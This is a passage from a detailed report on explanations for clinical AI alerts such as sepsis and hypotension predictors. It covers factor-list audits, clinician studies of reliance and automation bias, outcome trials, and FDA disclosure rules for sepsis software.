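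The criticisms therefore cast more doubt on the index's original accuracy figures than on its usefulness. The selection of data was flawed, and the index's correlation with mean pressure is hard to dismiss. But Enevoldsen and Vistisen presented their argument as a hypothesis, and only a direct comparison can show whether the remaining differences between the index and the pressure help patients.

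### What a factor list reveals, and what an audit adds

Attributions sometimes expose a shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Heatmaps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images, outside the lungs. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, so these details helped the models tell them apart. The models also did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

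That shortcut was easy to recognise because a letter in the corner of an X-ray can't be a sign of pneumonia. A lactate result, however, is a good sign of sepsis regardless of who ordered it or why. A list for the early Epic model might have shown "antibiotic order", which would have warned a careful doctor about that input, but not about a blood test that staff ordered because they already suspected sepsis. Researchers found that the model's AUROC fell to 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before the first order, which even a correct list for every patient would not have revealed.

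For the Hypotension Prediction Index, a list of features with "mean pressure" at the top would have been a useful clue that the alert might be restating a vital sign. But many of the index's features come from the same pressure wave, so a list could present one falling pressure as four separate reasons. No list could show an anaesthetist that the developers had left out stable patients in the grey zone.

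An auditor can learn more from a factor list by grouping the inputs by origin. SHAP values are additive, so the auditor can simply sum them within each group. Suppose a patient's score is 50 points above the baseline. The largest single entry is a routine breathing rate, at 12 points. Ten results from tests that staff ordered on suspicion add 23 points in total, and orders and treatments add the other 15. The usual list would put breathing rate first, although 38 of the 50 points depend on staff decisions.

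Such totals are a reason to investigate, but they don't measure how much the model copies doctors. A high lactate gives information about both the illness and the suspicion that led to the test, and SHAP can't separate the two. Yang and colleagues warn that neither feature importance nor a single removal test can establish how much clinical judgement contributed.

Removing a whole group of inputs helps an auditor measure how far the existing alerts depend on that group, provided the model isn't retrained. Retraining it instead measures how well a model could do with the remaining inputs. The comparison model that Kamran and colleagues trained without orders reached 0.60 before patients met sepsis criteria, close to the 0.62 of Epic's model, so orders may have added little at that stage. However, its inputs still included nursing scores, which partly reflect nurses' judgement.

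The easiest audit is to compare a model with a one-variable rule, and this would work for sepsis as well as for blood pressure. For sepsis, the rule could flag every patient for whom staff order a lactate test. In the data from Kamran and colleagues, 78% of the hospitalisations with sepsis included such an order, almost the same as the 79% that Epic's early model flagged by discharge. They do not report how many patients without sepsis had the test ordered, so the rule's PPV is unknown, but a hospital could count them in its own records before it pays for a model.

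## What explanations change in clinicians' decisions

An audit can establish what a model depends on, but not what a nurse will do with the list of factors on her screen. To find that out, researchers have asked clinicians whether they like an explanation, tested whether they can interpret it, measured whether it changes how often they follow the device, and tracked what happens to patients. Studies get scarcer in that order because they get harder to run, from half an hour to collect a clinician's opinion to thousands of patients for a study of deaths.

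### What clinicians like

Clinicians mostly like explanations, especially bar charts of contributing factors. In Haas and colleagues' heart-failure study, 12 of the 15 clinicians ranked the SHAP chart first, ahead of the counterfactuals and the anchor, and 10 ranked the anchor last.

The participants' comments suggest that they were judging plausibility. Ten of the 15 said the chart agreed with their clinical experience. One cardiologist said anyone in the job would have guessed the top factor, a blood marker called NT-proBNP. But this kind of agreement counted against the anchor. Ten participants found its two-condition rule too simple or said it told them nothing new.

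Nine participants also said they learned something from the SHAP chart about how accurate the prediction was. The chart contains no such information, because it divides up a score in the same way whether the score is right or wrong. A doctor may reasonably become suspicious if the top factor is absurd, but a sensible-looking chart is weak evidence that the prediction is correct. The participants saw only one prediction for one patient, so they could not discover this by comparing a right prediction with a wrong one.

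For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The alerts came from a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning score. For one patient, the interviewers showed the clinicians two lists of three factors, each from a different explanation method. The vital sign that later triggered the alarm was at the top of the first list and missing from the second.

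The disagreement didn't trouble most of the 14, provided that the alert was accurate. A senior nurse said that even a poorly explained alert would be a reason to find out what was wrong with the patient. That is sensible if the alert is reliable, but staff at the bedside don't know whether an alert is accurate when it appears, and Rahman and colleagues had deliberately chosen patients for whom the prediction was correct. With a device like Bayesian Health's, most of whose flags were false, staff would need the list to help them decide whether to believe the alert, so two conflicting lists would matter much more.

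Doctors and nurses may also want different amounts of detail. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, 2026) describes a prototype that recommends ventilator settings and explains them on two levels. The first level shows how certain the recommendation is and warns of unusual input values. The second shows which inputs were available, how much each one mattered and a simplified set of rules. Four resident physicians and four intensive-care nurses tried it. Both groups liked the first level. The physicians also found the second level useful, while the nurses found it too detailed. The study is too small to establish a difference between the professions, and it tested ventilator advice rather than alerts. Still, the result is a reason for manufacturers to test displays on nurses as well as doctors, especially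 since nurses are the first to see an alert on many wards.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) compared clinicians' views of a model's output with and without an explanation. Unlike some studies, it found that the explanation made no statistically significant difference to their satisfaction, trust or sense of understanding. Most clinicians were fairly positive about the output alone. Those who most wanted to know the contributing factors tended to find it least helpful, so an average over all clinicians may hide a group for whom the explanation matters.

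### What clinicians understand

The makers of the ImmunoScore have tested whether clinicians can read its factor list. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026), Watson, Staples and colleagues showed 15 nurses and 15 doctors or other prescribers the device's screen with and without the list, using data from real patients. Each clinician completed eight assessments. They interpreted the list's SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they said the list improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result, and all 30 clinicians preferred the screen with the list.

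Watson and several of the other authors work for Prenosis, which makes the device, so an independent repeat would be useful. The study's main limit, though, is what it measured. The first outcome was whether clinicians read the chart correctly, for instance by recognising that a long red bar marks an input that raised the score. They can do that even if the chart misdescribes the model. The second outcome was self-reported understanding, which can't detect misunderstandings that clinicians are unaware of. Neither outcome required anyone to make a decision about a patient, and the abstract gives no separate result for patients whose score was wrong.

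In their later paper on the ImmunoScore's accuracy, Watson and colleagues describe the clinical interpretability of the SHAP values as "separately validated". A hospital should read this as a claim that clinicians can follow the chart, not as evidence that the chart is faithful to the model or improves care.

A harder test of understanding would be to have clinicians predict what the model will do. A researcher could show them the factor list for a patient with a score of 60, say that a repeat lactate was normal, and ask whether the alert would continue. Nobody could be sure of the answer from the list alone, because a SHAP list can't show how its factors combine. The test might help the list's designers discover this limitation.

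In these studies, the effect of an explanation's format can also be mistaken for the effect of its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. Participants reported better comprehension and more trust with Occlusion-1. When the researchers took format into account, most of this advantage disappeared, and what remained seemed to reflect a preference for text over charts. The German heart specialists tended to prefer visual formats, and one said that pictures work better than text in everyday practice. A manufacturer that tests one method as a chart and another as a paragraph therefore can't tell whether users responded to the method or the format.

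### How researchers score reliance

A clinician relies on a device appropriately if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Researchers usually measure this by asking for her decision before and after she sees the device's output. The cases that matter are those where her first decision differs from the output and one of the two is correct.

| First decision | Device | Final decision | Scored as |
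|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate scepticism |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias |

Automation bias means following a device's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In the last row, the clinician's first decision was correct, which shows that she had enough evidence to get it right. The term also covers errors of omission, such as failing to attend to a sick patient because no alert appeared, although few experiments on explanations test for these errors.

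Two percentages summarise the table: the share of correctable mistakes that the device corrected, and the share of correct decisions that clinicians kept despite wrong advice. For the dermatologists described earlier, these were 10% and 86%. An explanation that only makes the device more persuasive will raise the first percentage and lower the second.

Overall accuracy can conceal this exchange. In an invented example, two displays for the same device affect decisions as follows.

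| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions when the device is right | 90% | 95% |
| Right decisions when the device is wrong | 60% | 30% |
| Overall, if the device is right 90 times in 100 | 87% | 88.5% |
| Overall, if the device is right 12 times in 100 | 64% | 38% |

Display B is more persuasive. It looks slightly better in an experiment where the device is nearly always right, and far worse when most of its alerts are false, as they are for sepsis on a general ward. The last row exaggerates the harm, because real staff would soon notice that most alerts were false and trust the device less, and because a missed case of sepsis is much worse than an unnecessary examination. But it shows why results from experiments with a mostly correct AI may not carry over to alerts.

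When the decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (device's advice − first decision)

If a doctor plans to order 2 units of blood, sees a recommendation of 6 and then orders 4, her weight of advice is (4 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The formula doesn't measure whether the recommendation was good. If the patient needed only 2 units, a weight of 0.5 means the advice did harm.

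Hur and colleagues (2025) measured weight of advice in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*. They asked 63 surgeons and physicians to decide how much blood to order for an operation in each of six written cases. The average was 0.50 for the AI's recommendation alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart added, and 0.73 with the chart and a clinical explanation in words. Trust and satisfaction rose in the same order.

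The result is good evidence that explanations can change decisions, and that medical prose changes them more than a chart does. Whether the decisions improve depends on the advice. The most persuasive version was also the furthest from the model's calculation, because someone who has never seen how the model produced a recommendation can still write a text that makes clinical sense of it. A manufacturer could increase acceptance by much the same amount with text that was plausible but unfaithful to the model's calculation.

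### Sepsis predictions that were sometimes wrong

Experiments that include wrong predictions are more informative. *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) tested two interfaces for SepsisVision, a system that predicts sepsis risk. The explanatory interface showed a fixed summary of the important factors with a clinical interpretation in words. The exploratory interface let users question the model interactively. Seventeen clinicians used both, in varying order, and judged three patients with each, two with correct predictions and one with a wrong prediction.

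After seeing the AI's prediction, participants made 37 of 51 decisions correctly with the fixed summary (72.5%) and 38 of 51 with the interactive version (74.5%). They moved towards the AI's prediction whether or not it was right, so their accuracy rose when it was correct and fell when it was wrong. Accuracy fell most, by 40 percentage points, when the interactive version wrongly predicted sepsis.

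| Response to the wrong prediction | Fixed summary | Interactive version |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Appropriate scepticism, all participants | 65% | 47% |
| Appropriate scepticism, with intensive-care experience | 86% | 86% |
| Appropriate scepticism, with less experience | 50% | 20% |

The less experienced clinicians seem to have been worse at resisting a wrong prediction when they could explore the model. But the percentages are consistent with only seven experienced and ten less experienced participants. If those numbers are right, five of the ten resisted with the fixed summary and two with the interactive version, a difference of three people. Each participant saw only one wrong prediction per interface, and Fredriksdotter and colleagues did not run significance tests on the comparison by experience.

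Participants' average confidence also rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after they used the interactive version, but their accuracy did not improve. This fits the idea that exploring a model feels like checking it. A doctor who has clicked through several views of a wrong prediction may believe she has tested it, even though all the views came from the same model.

Both interfaces included explanations, so the study can't show whether either was better or worse than a risk score alone. Testing that would require a group that sees only the score.

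### A biased model and its heatmaps

The best-known experiment of that kind is a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were heatmaps over the X-ray.

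For three patients, the predictions came from an ordinary model. For another three, they came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions added to or took away from that accuracy.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
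|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the study with the same title, concludes that the explanations did not reduce the effect of the biased predictions. The heatmaps seem to have recovered 2.3 points of accuracy (calculated from unrounded figures), a gain that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible, but the heatmaps clearly did not restore the clinicians' accuracy.

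According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps pointed explicitly at irrelevant parts of the image, such as low bone density in patients over 80. They gave a fair indication of what was wrong, but most clinicians did not use it. This result challenges the belief that faithful explanations will let clinicians catch a model's mistakes.

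Several features of the experiment may have made this harder than it would be in practice. Hospital physicians are less expert than radiologists at reading X-rays. The clinicians had no training with the model and saw only three biased predictions, too few to notice a pattern. A busy physician might also not connect colour over the ribs with bone density, as the researchers might. The experiment did not include a written explanation such as "this score is high mainly because the patient is over 80", which might have worked better.

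### Prescribing in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for 16 patients on a computer. Some cases came with no extra information, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a simple explanation. The AI's recommendation changed the doctors' prescriptions substantially, but adding the explanation did not change them further. The doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much it influenced them.

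This seems to conflict with Hur and colleagues' finding that a SHAP chart increased acceptance. The tasks, doctors and explanations were all different, so both results may be right in their own settings. A doctor ordering blood for a planned operation can take time over a chart. In intensive care, doctors adjust these doses constantly and often disagree about them, so they may treat any recommendation as one more opinion without looking into the reasons for it.

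Two simulation studies tested clinicians at a mock bedside rather than on a computer screen, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their initial prescriptions varied widely even for the same patient, which makes reliance harder to score because there may be no single correct dose. The investigators classed recommendations as safe or unsafe instead.

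*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where physicians looked while they treated six simulated patients with sepsis. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. But they did not look appreciably longer at any of the four types of explanation on the screen, even though they had the most reason to ask why the AI had made a recommendation when it was unsafe. They also did not look more at the explanations they later rated as more useful.

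*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* gives good reason to distrust questionnaires as a measure of whether physicians use an explanation, although the evidence has two limits. Eye movements are an imperfect guide to thought, because a physician can look at a chart without taking it in or grasp it at a glance. The six cases were also quite clear. In a pilot, doctors agreed with 93% of the investigators' safe and unsafe ratings.

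### Images and written explanations

There are more experiments on medical imaging than on alerts, and in them the AI's prediction usually affects clinicians' decisions more than the explanation does. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap's added gain, about seven of the 875 readings, was not statistically significant. By then the surgeons were considering each scan for the third time, so extra practice should have favoured the heatmap. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

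A newer study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, suggests that explanations can make clinicians' decisions worse than a prediction alone. Digital Health Insights reports that primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions. They saw a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation written by a language model, or example images of similar conditions. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The written explanations raised confidence even when the model was wrong, and participants often found vague or generic reasons more convincing than specific ones.

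If the preference for vague reasons holds for alerts, it is a serious problem when a language model turns lists of factors into prose. "Signs of infection with haemodynamic changes" would fit almost any flagged patient, while a nurse can check and possibly reject "lactate 2.4, up from 1.9 at 6 a.m." But clinicians resisted wrong guidance better than lay people did, so tests on the public probably overstate the danger for hospital staff.

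Individual clinicians may also respond differently to the same explanation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied how sonographers responded to a model's predictions and explanations, and found that some performed worse with the explanations than without them. They say the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions is still poorly understood.

High compliance can be worrying because clinicians may be following wrong predictions too. In a student thesis, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed explained predictions about COVID-19 patients 86% of the time, although only half of the predictions were correct. They must therefore have followed at least 72% of the wrong predictions, since correct ones could account for at most 50 of the 86 percentage points, leaving 36 of the 50 points for wrong ones. A student thesis with a small sample is weak evidence, and the study had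 no comparison group without explanations to show how much of this compliance the explanations caused.

### Patient outcomes

Several deployed alerts have been followed by fewer deaths, and their screens gave different kinds of reasons.

| Alert | Design | Main result | What staff saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, for sepsis | Comparison of alerts confirmed within three hours with the rest | Mortality 3.3 points lower after adjustment | The measurements with their values, the most important ones starred |
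| COMPOSER, for sepsis | Before and after introduction | Mortality 1.9 points lower than expected | Risk score and main factors |
| AI-ECG, for risk of death | Randomised trial | Mortality within 90 days 3.6%, against 4.3% | A report and a warning that the patient was at high risk |

The TREWS result comes from *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022). They followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone ordered antibiotics. Patients fared better if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may also confirm alerts sooner in clear-cut cases or on well-staffed wards, and those patients might have done better even without an alert.

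Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared about five months of COMPOSER's use in two emergency departments with the two years before, covering 6,217 patients with sepsis. They used the earlier trend to estimate what mortality would have been without the system. Actual mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 17%, and staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments more often, by 5 percentage points. The study had no comparison hospitals that continued as before over the same months, so it's hard to exclude other causes, such as a milder winter or a separate campaign on sepsis.

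Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a stronger test in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. They randomised 39 physicians in Taiwan, who treated 15,965 patients, to receive the AI's warnings or not. The hazard ratio for death was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99, so the result only just reached significance. The benefit was concentrated in patients whose ECG the AI had classed as high-risk, and these patients also received more intensive care if their physician got the warning. The warning gave only a level of risk, so the physician had to examine the patient to find a cause. The HeRO trial, described earlier, also reported fewer deaths when a score was displayed without reasons.

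Two later randomised trials add to the evidence that alerts help. Rossetti and colleagues (2025) assigned hospital units to use CONCERN, the score that draws on nurses' behaviour, or to continue as usual. Across about 60,000 hospital stays, the risk of death was roughly a third lower in the units with the score. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert that used no AI. It appeared when a patient had two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state), so the rule fully explained each alert. Deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15% in relative terms.

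None of these studies isolates the effect of the explanation, because each compared an alert with no alert, or a prompt response with a slow one. Everyone who received a COMPOSER alert also received its list of factors, so we can't tell from the results whether the list saved lives, made no difference or slightly reduced the benefit. Comparing the trials doesn't isolate the effect either, because the AI-ECG warning and the sepsis alerts differed in the condition, the hospital, the treatment and the staff as well as in the reasons they gave.

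A trial could separate the effect of the factor list from that of the alert by randomising staff to the same alert with or without the list. Nobody has done this with deaths as the outcome, probably because the trial would have to be so large. If mortality were 10% with the alert alone and 9.5% with the list added, a trial would need roughly 55,000 patients with sepsis in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of decisions could be much smaller. If staff treated 50% of false alerts as real without the list and 40% with it, just under 400 false alerts in each group would be enough, or somewhat more if the same clinicians answered many of them. A hospital with a busy sepsis alert could collect that number in a few months.

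### How a preferred explanation can worsen decisions

A convincing list of reasons should change a doctor's mind only if such lists are more common with correct alerts than with false ones. Suppose 11.7% of a device's alerts are correct, as in the Bayesian Health study, and it shows a convincing list with 90% of its correct alerts and 80% of its false ones. An alert with a convincing list then has about a 13% chance of being correct, barely above the 11.7% for all alerts. If only 30% of false alerts had a convincing list, the list would be more useful, because it would raise the chance to about 28%.

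Clinicians can't tell which of these two devices they are using. When a high lactate appears beside a flag, it isn't separate evidence, because the model flagged the patient partly on the basis of that lactate, but to the clinician it feels like confirmation. The more closely a list resembles a doctor's own reasoning, the more clinicians tend to like it and the less likely they are to question it. In interviews by Rahman and colleagues, 12 of the 14 participants cited this alignment as a source of trust.

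Explanations can also replace the check they are meant to prompt. If a nurse has two minutes, time spent reading the screen is time not spent looking at the patient. If she finds the listed reasons convincing enough, she may feel that she has already done the check. Users of the interactive SepsisVision screen became more confident, which is consistent with this, but the study did not measure what they would have done with the time.

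*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a way to test whether clinicians notice when a list of factors is false. In ten cases, the researchers randomly shuffled the factors and their contributions, then showed clinicians the AI's insulin dose with the false explanation, without telling them it was false. They scored the effect on the accuracy of the dose and the clinician's confidence.

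The study did not test false explanations that make medical sense. Experts first reviewed the false explanations to make sure that none could pass for a rare but plausible case, so clinicians could reject the medically odd lists they saw using medical knowledge alone. This gap matters for alerts because that knowledge would not expose a sensible but wrong list, such as the earlier one headed by lactate when a consultation order had driven the score.

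### Training and better formats

Supporters of explanations reply that these experiments tested novices with poor displays. The clinicians in the study of biased models had never used the heatmaps before. In the heart-failure study, several participants found the units on the SHAP chart unclear until they received a brief explanation. A few months of practice would probably make a difference. There are also some positive results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, although the advice in that experiment, mentioned earlier, was always correct.

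Training can teach people to read a display, but there is less evidence that it teaches them when to overrule one. In the SepsisVision study, the participants who resisted wrong predictions were those with intensive-care experience, which suggests that knowing the illness protected them more than knowing how to read explanations. Staff can learn a device's weaknesses only if someone tells them how its alerts turned out. Eleven of the 14 experts Rahman and colleagues interviewed said trust depends on repeated use and on seeing whether predictions prove accurate. Staff might therefore learn more from a monthly summary of false alerts and the factors each one listed than from a course on SHAP values.

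Better explanation formats are more promising, but most proposals are based on what users say they prefer. Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend a simple summary by default, with optional interactive features. Their participants suggested much the same, and eight of the 15 clinicians in the heart-failure study also wanted to combine several kinds of explanation. Neither study had participants use a combined design on wrong predictions. If inexperienced staff are both the most curious to open interactive features and the ones misled by them, the combined design could still mislead them.

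There is somewhat better support for having users form their own view first. In the skin-lesion study, people relied on the AI more when they saw the explanation before forming their own view. HospiMedica reports a suggestion that interfaces ask users to commit to a first hypothesis before showing them the AI's output. This suits a doctor who opens an X-ray and then asks for a second opinion. It is harder to apply to an alert, which arrives unrequested and gives its conclusion first, when the nurse may not have thought about that patient for an hour.

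A device could still hold back the factor list. The alert would appear at once, and the list would open after the nurse recorded what she found at the bedside. Her findings would be more independent of the device because she wouldn't have seen the list, and the hospital would have a record of her judgement to compare with it. This would add a step during a possible emergency, for staff who may already be ignoring alerts because they take too long. A hospital could measure any delay in the same small trial by comparing the time from alert to treatment for patients who turned out to have sepsis.

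## What regulators require a device to disclose

A manufacturer that shows no factor list with its alerts usually breaks no rule. Regulators in the US and the EU require a good deal of information about how a device works in general, but hardly any about why it issued a particular alert. It helps to keep three duties apart:

- explaining the model in general, such as its inputs, its training data and how often it is right
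- explaining one alert, such as what raised this patient's score at 2 a.m.
- keeping records from which somebody can examine that alert later

A manufacturer can fulfil one of these duties and neglect the others. Even if a manual lists every input and gives the PPV, a nurse can't use it to find out why the device flagged the patient in bed 6. A complete log of scores may help an investigator a year later, but it doesn't help the nurse understand the alert.

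### The independent-review criterion

In the US, explanation helps to decide whether software counts as a medical device at all. In 2016 Congress excluded some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on which software qualifies. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as ECG leads.
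2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the current version. For software to meet the independent-review criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. These disclosures explain the model in general, but FDA also recommends that the output include information about the individual patient, such as missing or corrupted inputs, and adds that clinicians benefit from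 understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient".

In one of FDA's examples, a missing explanation is part of the reason the software counts as a device. The software reads a patient's record, including her latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Although the task isn't urgent, FDA considers the software a device because the manufacturer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the training and validation data, and provides nothing about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A list of the factors behind each recommendation could have fixed the last problem.

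FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the independent-review criterion, even if it lists the factors behind its alert. Congress exempted software only if clinicians can check its recommendations and use their own judgement, and in an emergency they are unlikely to have time to do so. FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, since they can't properly consider other information. Its examples of devices therefore include software that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's medical information and alerts a clinician, however well the screen explains the result.

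Most alerts would remain devices even without this argument. Software that detects seizures or arrhythmias analyses a signal, so it fails the first criterion. FDA says that software that warns of deterioration from hourly heart rates and oxygen readings in the health record also fails this criterion, because such repeated measurements form a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally don't, though FDA concedes that the two cases lie on a continuum. In FDA's view, the sepsis alarm also fails the third criterion, because it gives a specific diagnostic output instead of supporting the clinician's own decision.

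FDA's treatment of a program can depend on how far ahead it predicts. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA regulates it as a device.

### Objections to FDA's reasoning

Critics of the 2022 version of FDA's guidance on clinical decision support said that Congress had never mentioned time. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, a blog post by an insurer, Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the guidance deviated unacceptably from the statute. FDA then treated time-critical use as a failure of the third criterion, which concerns recommendations. The law firm Covington notes that the 2026 version moves the point to the independent-review criterion and leaves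 FDA's overall approach unchanged. The National Law Review found that the text of 6 January still linked time-critical use to the third criterion in at least one place. In its revision note for 29 January, FDA describes deleting a reference to time-critical decisions as a minor correction.

The argument is easier to defend in its new place, since reviewing anything takes time. But it is stronger for cardiac arrest than for sepsis, where staff took more than an hour to evaluate many of the TREWS alerts. A doctor who reaches an alert after 90 minutes could in principle have spent five of them on the reasons for it. FDA would presumably answer that time spent on other patients is not available for review.

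Covington also objects that FDA has still not defined "time critical". FDA's examples don't make the cutoff clear. The cardiovascular example's 24 hours suggests a limit, but FDA also counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements as time-critical, and gives no horizon for that prediction. A manufacturer whose software gave five days' warning couldn't tell from the guidance whether it was time-critical.

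In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Cooley, another law firm, attacks the evidence for FDA's claim about automation bias. The firm points out that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their working lives, and that FDA supports the claim with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The first point is weak, because a doctor who is good at judging a sick patient quickly may not be good at judging a model quickly.

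The second point is stronger. Clinicians followed wrong predictions in newer experiments, such as the one with biased X-ray models, so FDA could have cited better evidence for automation bias in general. But that experiment didn't compare hurried clinicians with unhurried ones, so it doesn't support the claim that urgency makes the bias worse.

In the same experiment, most participants missed the bias despite the heatmaps. If clinicians often fail to use the explanations they are given, the independent-review criterion may be too lenient for software that supports non-urgent decisions, a possibility the law firms don't mention.

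FDA's position has also had limited effect on some products. When the agency published the 2022 version of its guidance, MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were using sepsis tools that lacked FDA clearance, including Epic's. The guidance is not binding, although the statute it interprets is.

The criterion gives makers of urgent alerts no incentive to explain them better, because their product is a device either way. Even for other software, FDA does not recommend testing whether an explanation matches how the model works. It suggests usability testing in some cases, but a list of plausible factors could pass that testing even if it misrepresented what the model used.

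### What sepsis software must disclose

Once software counts as a device, its maker must follow the rules for that device's class. FDA created a class for sepsis software (21 CFR 880.6316) when it authorised the ImmunoScore, and the class also covers substantially equivalent devices, such as Bayesian Health's. Devices in the class may include alarms. In its April 2024 order, FDA set seven "special controls" that every device in the class must meet.

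| Special control | Main requirements | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical testing | Representative patients, a justified method of deciding who had sepsis, separate training and test data, results by subgroup | FDA |
| Non-clinical testing | Effects of input errors and missing inputs, reproducible outputs, a check that risk scores are monotonic | FDA |
| Software | Verification, validation and hazard analysis | FDA |
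| Human factors | Evidence that users can operate the device safely and interpret its results correctly | FDA |
| User interface | Information needed to interpret the output, presented with it | Clinicians |
| Labelling | Data sources, validation results, inputs and outputs, situations in which the device may perform worse | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Performance after sale | A plan to detect changes in performance, find their sources and tell users how the device currently performs | The manufacturer and users |

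The interface control comes closest to a duty to explain an alert. It requires each output to be accompanied by the information needed to interpret it, including a summary of the development and validation data, the validation results with any groups for whom the device may perform worse, and a description of the inputs and outputs. This information is the same for every patient. The ImmunoScore's screen has a link labelled "How does it work and what does it mean?", which opens information of this general kind, according to the decision summary republished by Innolitics.

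The word "including" means the list isn't exhaustive, so an FDA reviewer could argue that nobody can interpret a bare "Sepsis Risk High" without knowing what raised the score. But the order doesn't expressly require that information, so the factor lists on both sepsis devices go beyond what it requires in so many words. No control requires a manufacturer that shows such a list to prove that it is faithful. The reproducibility control applies to outputs in general and doesn't test faithfulness.

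The FDA recognises overreliance as a risk of these devices. It addresses this risk through the human-factors assessment, the interface control and labelling. The labelling must state that nobody should use the output as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. That statement is sensible, but a nurse looking at an alert is unlikely to have the labelling open.

The order does not require logging of individual alerts. A manufacturer needs data for its performance plan, but it could count flags and diagnoses without keeping the inputs behind each flag. General device law adds a duty to report adverse events. FDA's *Product Classification* also lists the class as ineligible for summary malfunction reporting, so manufacturers can't bundle malfunctions into periodic summaries. These reports exist only if somebody notices that something went wrong, which is least likely when a device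 gives no alert. Prenosis designed the ImmunoScore to store its scores and supporting outputs, though the special controls don't expressly require it.

### Low blood pressure and radiology triage

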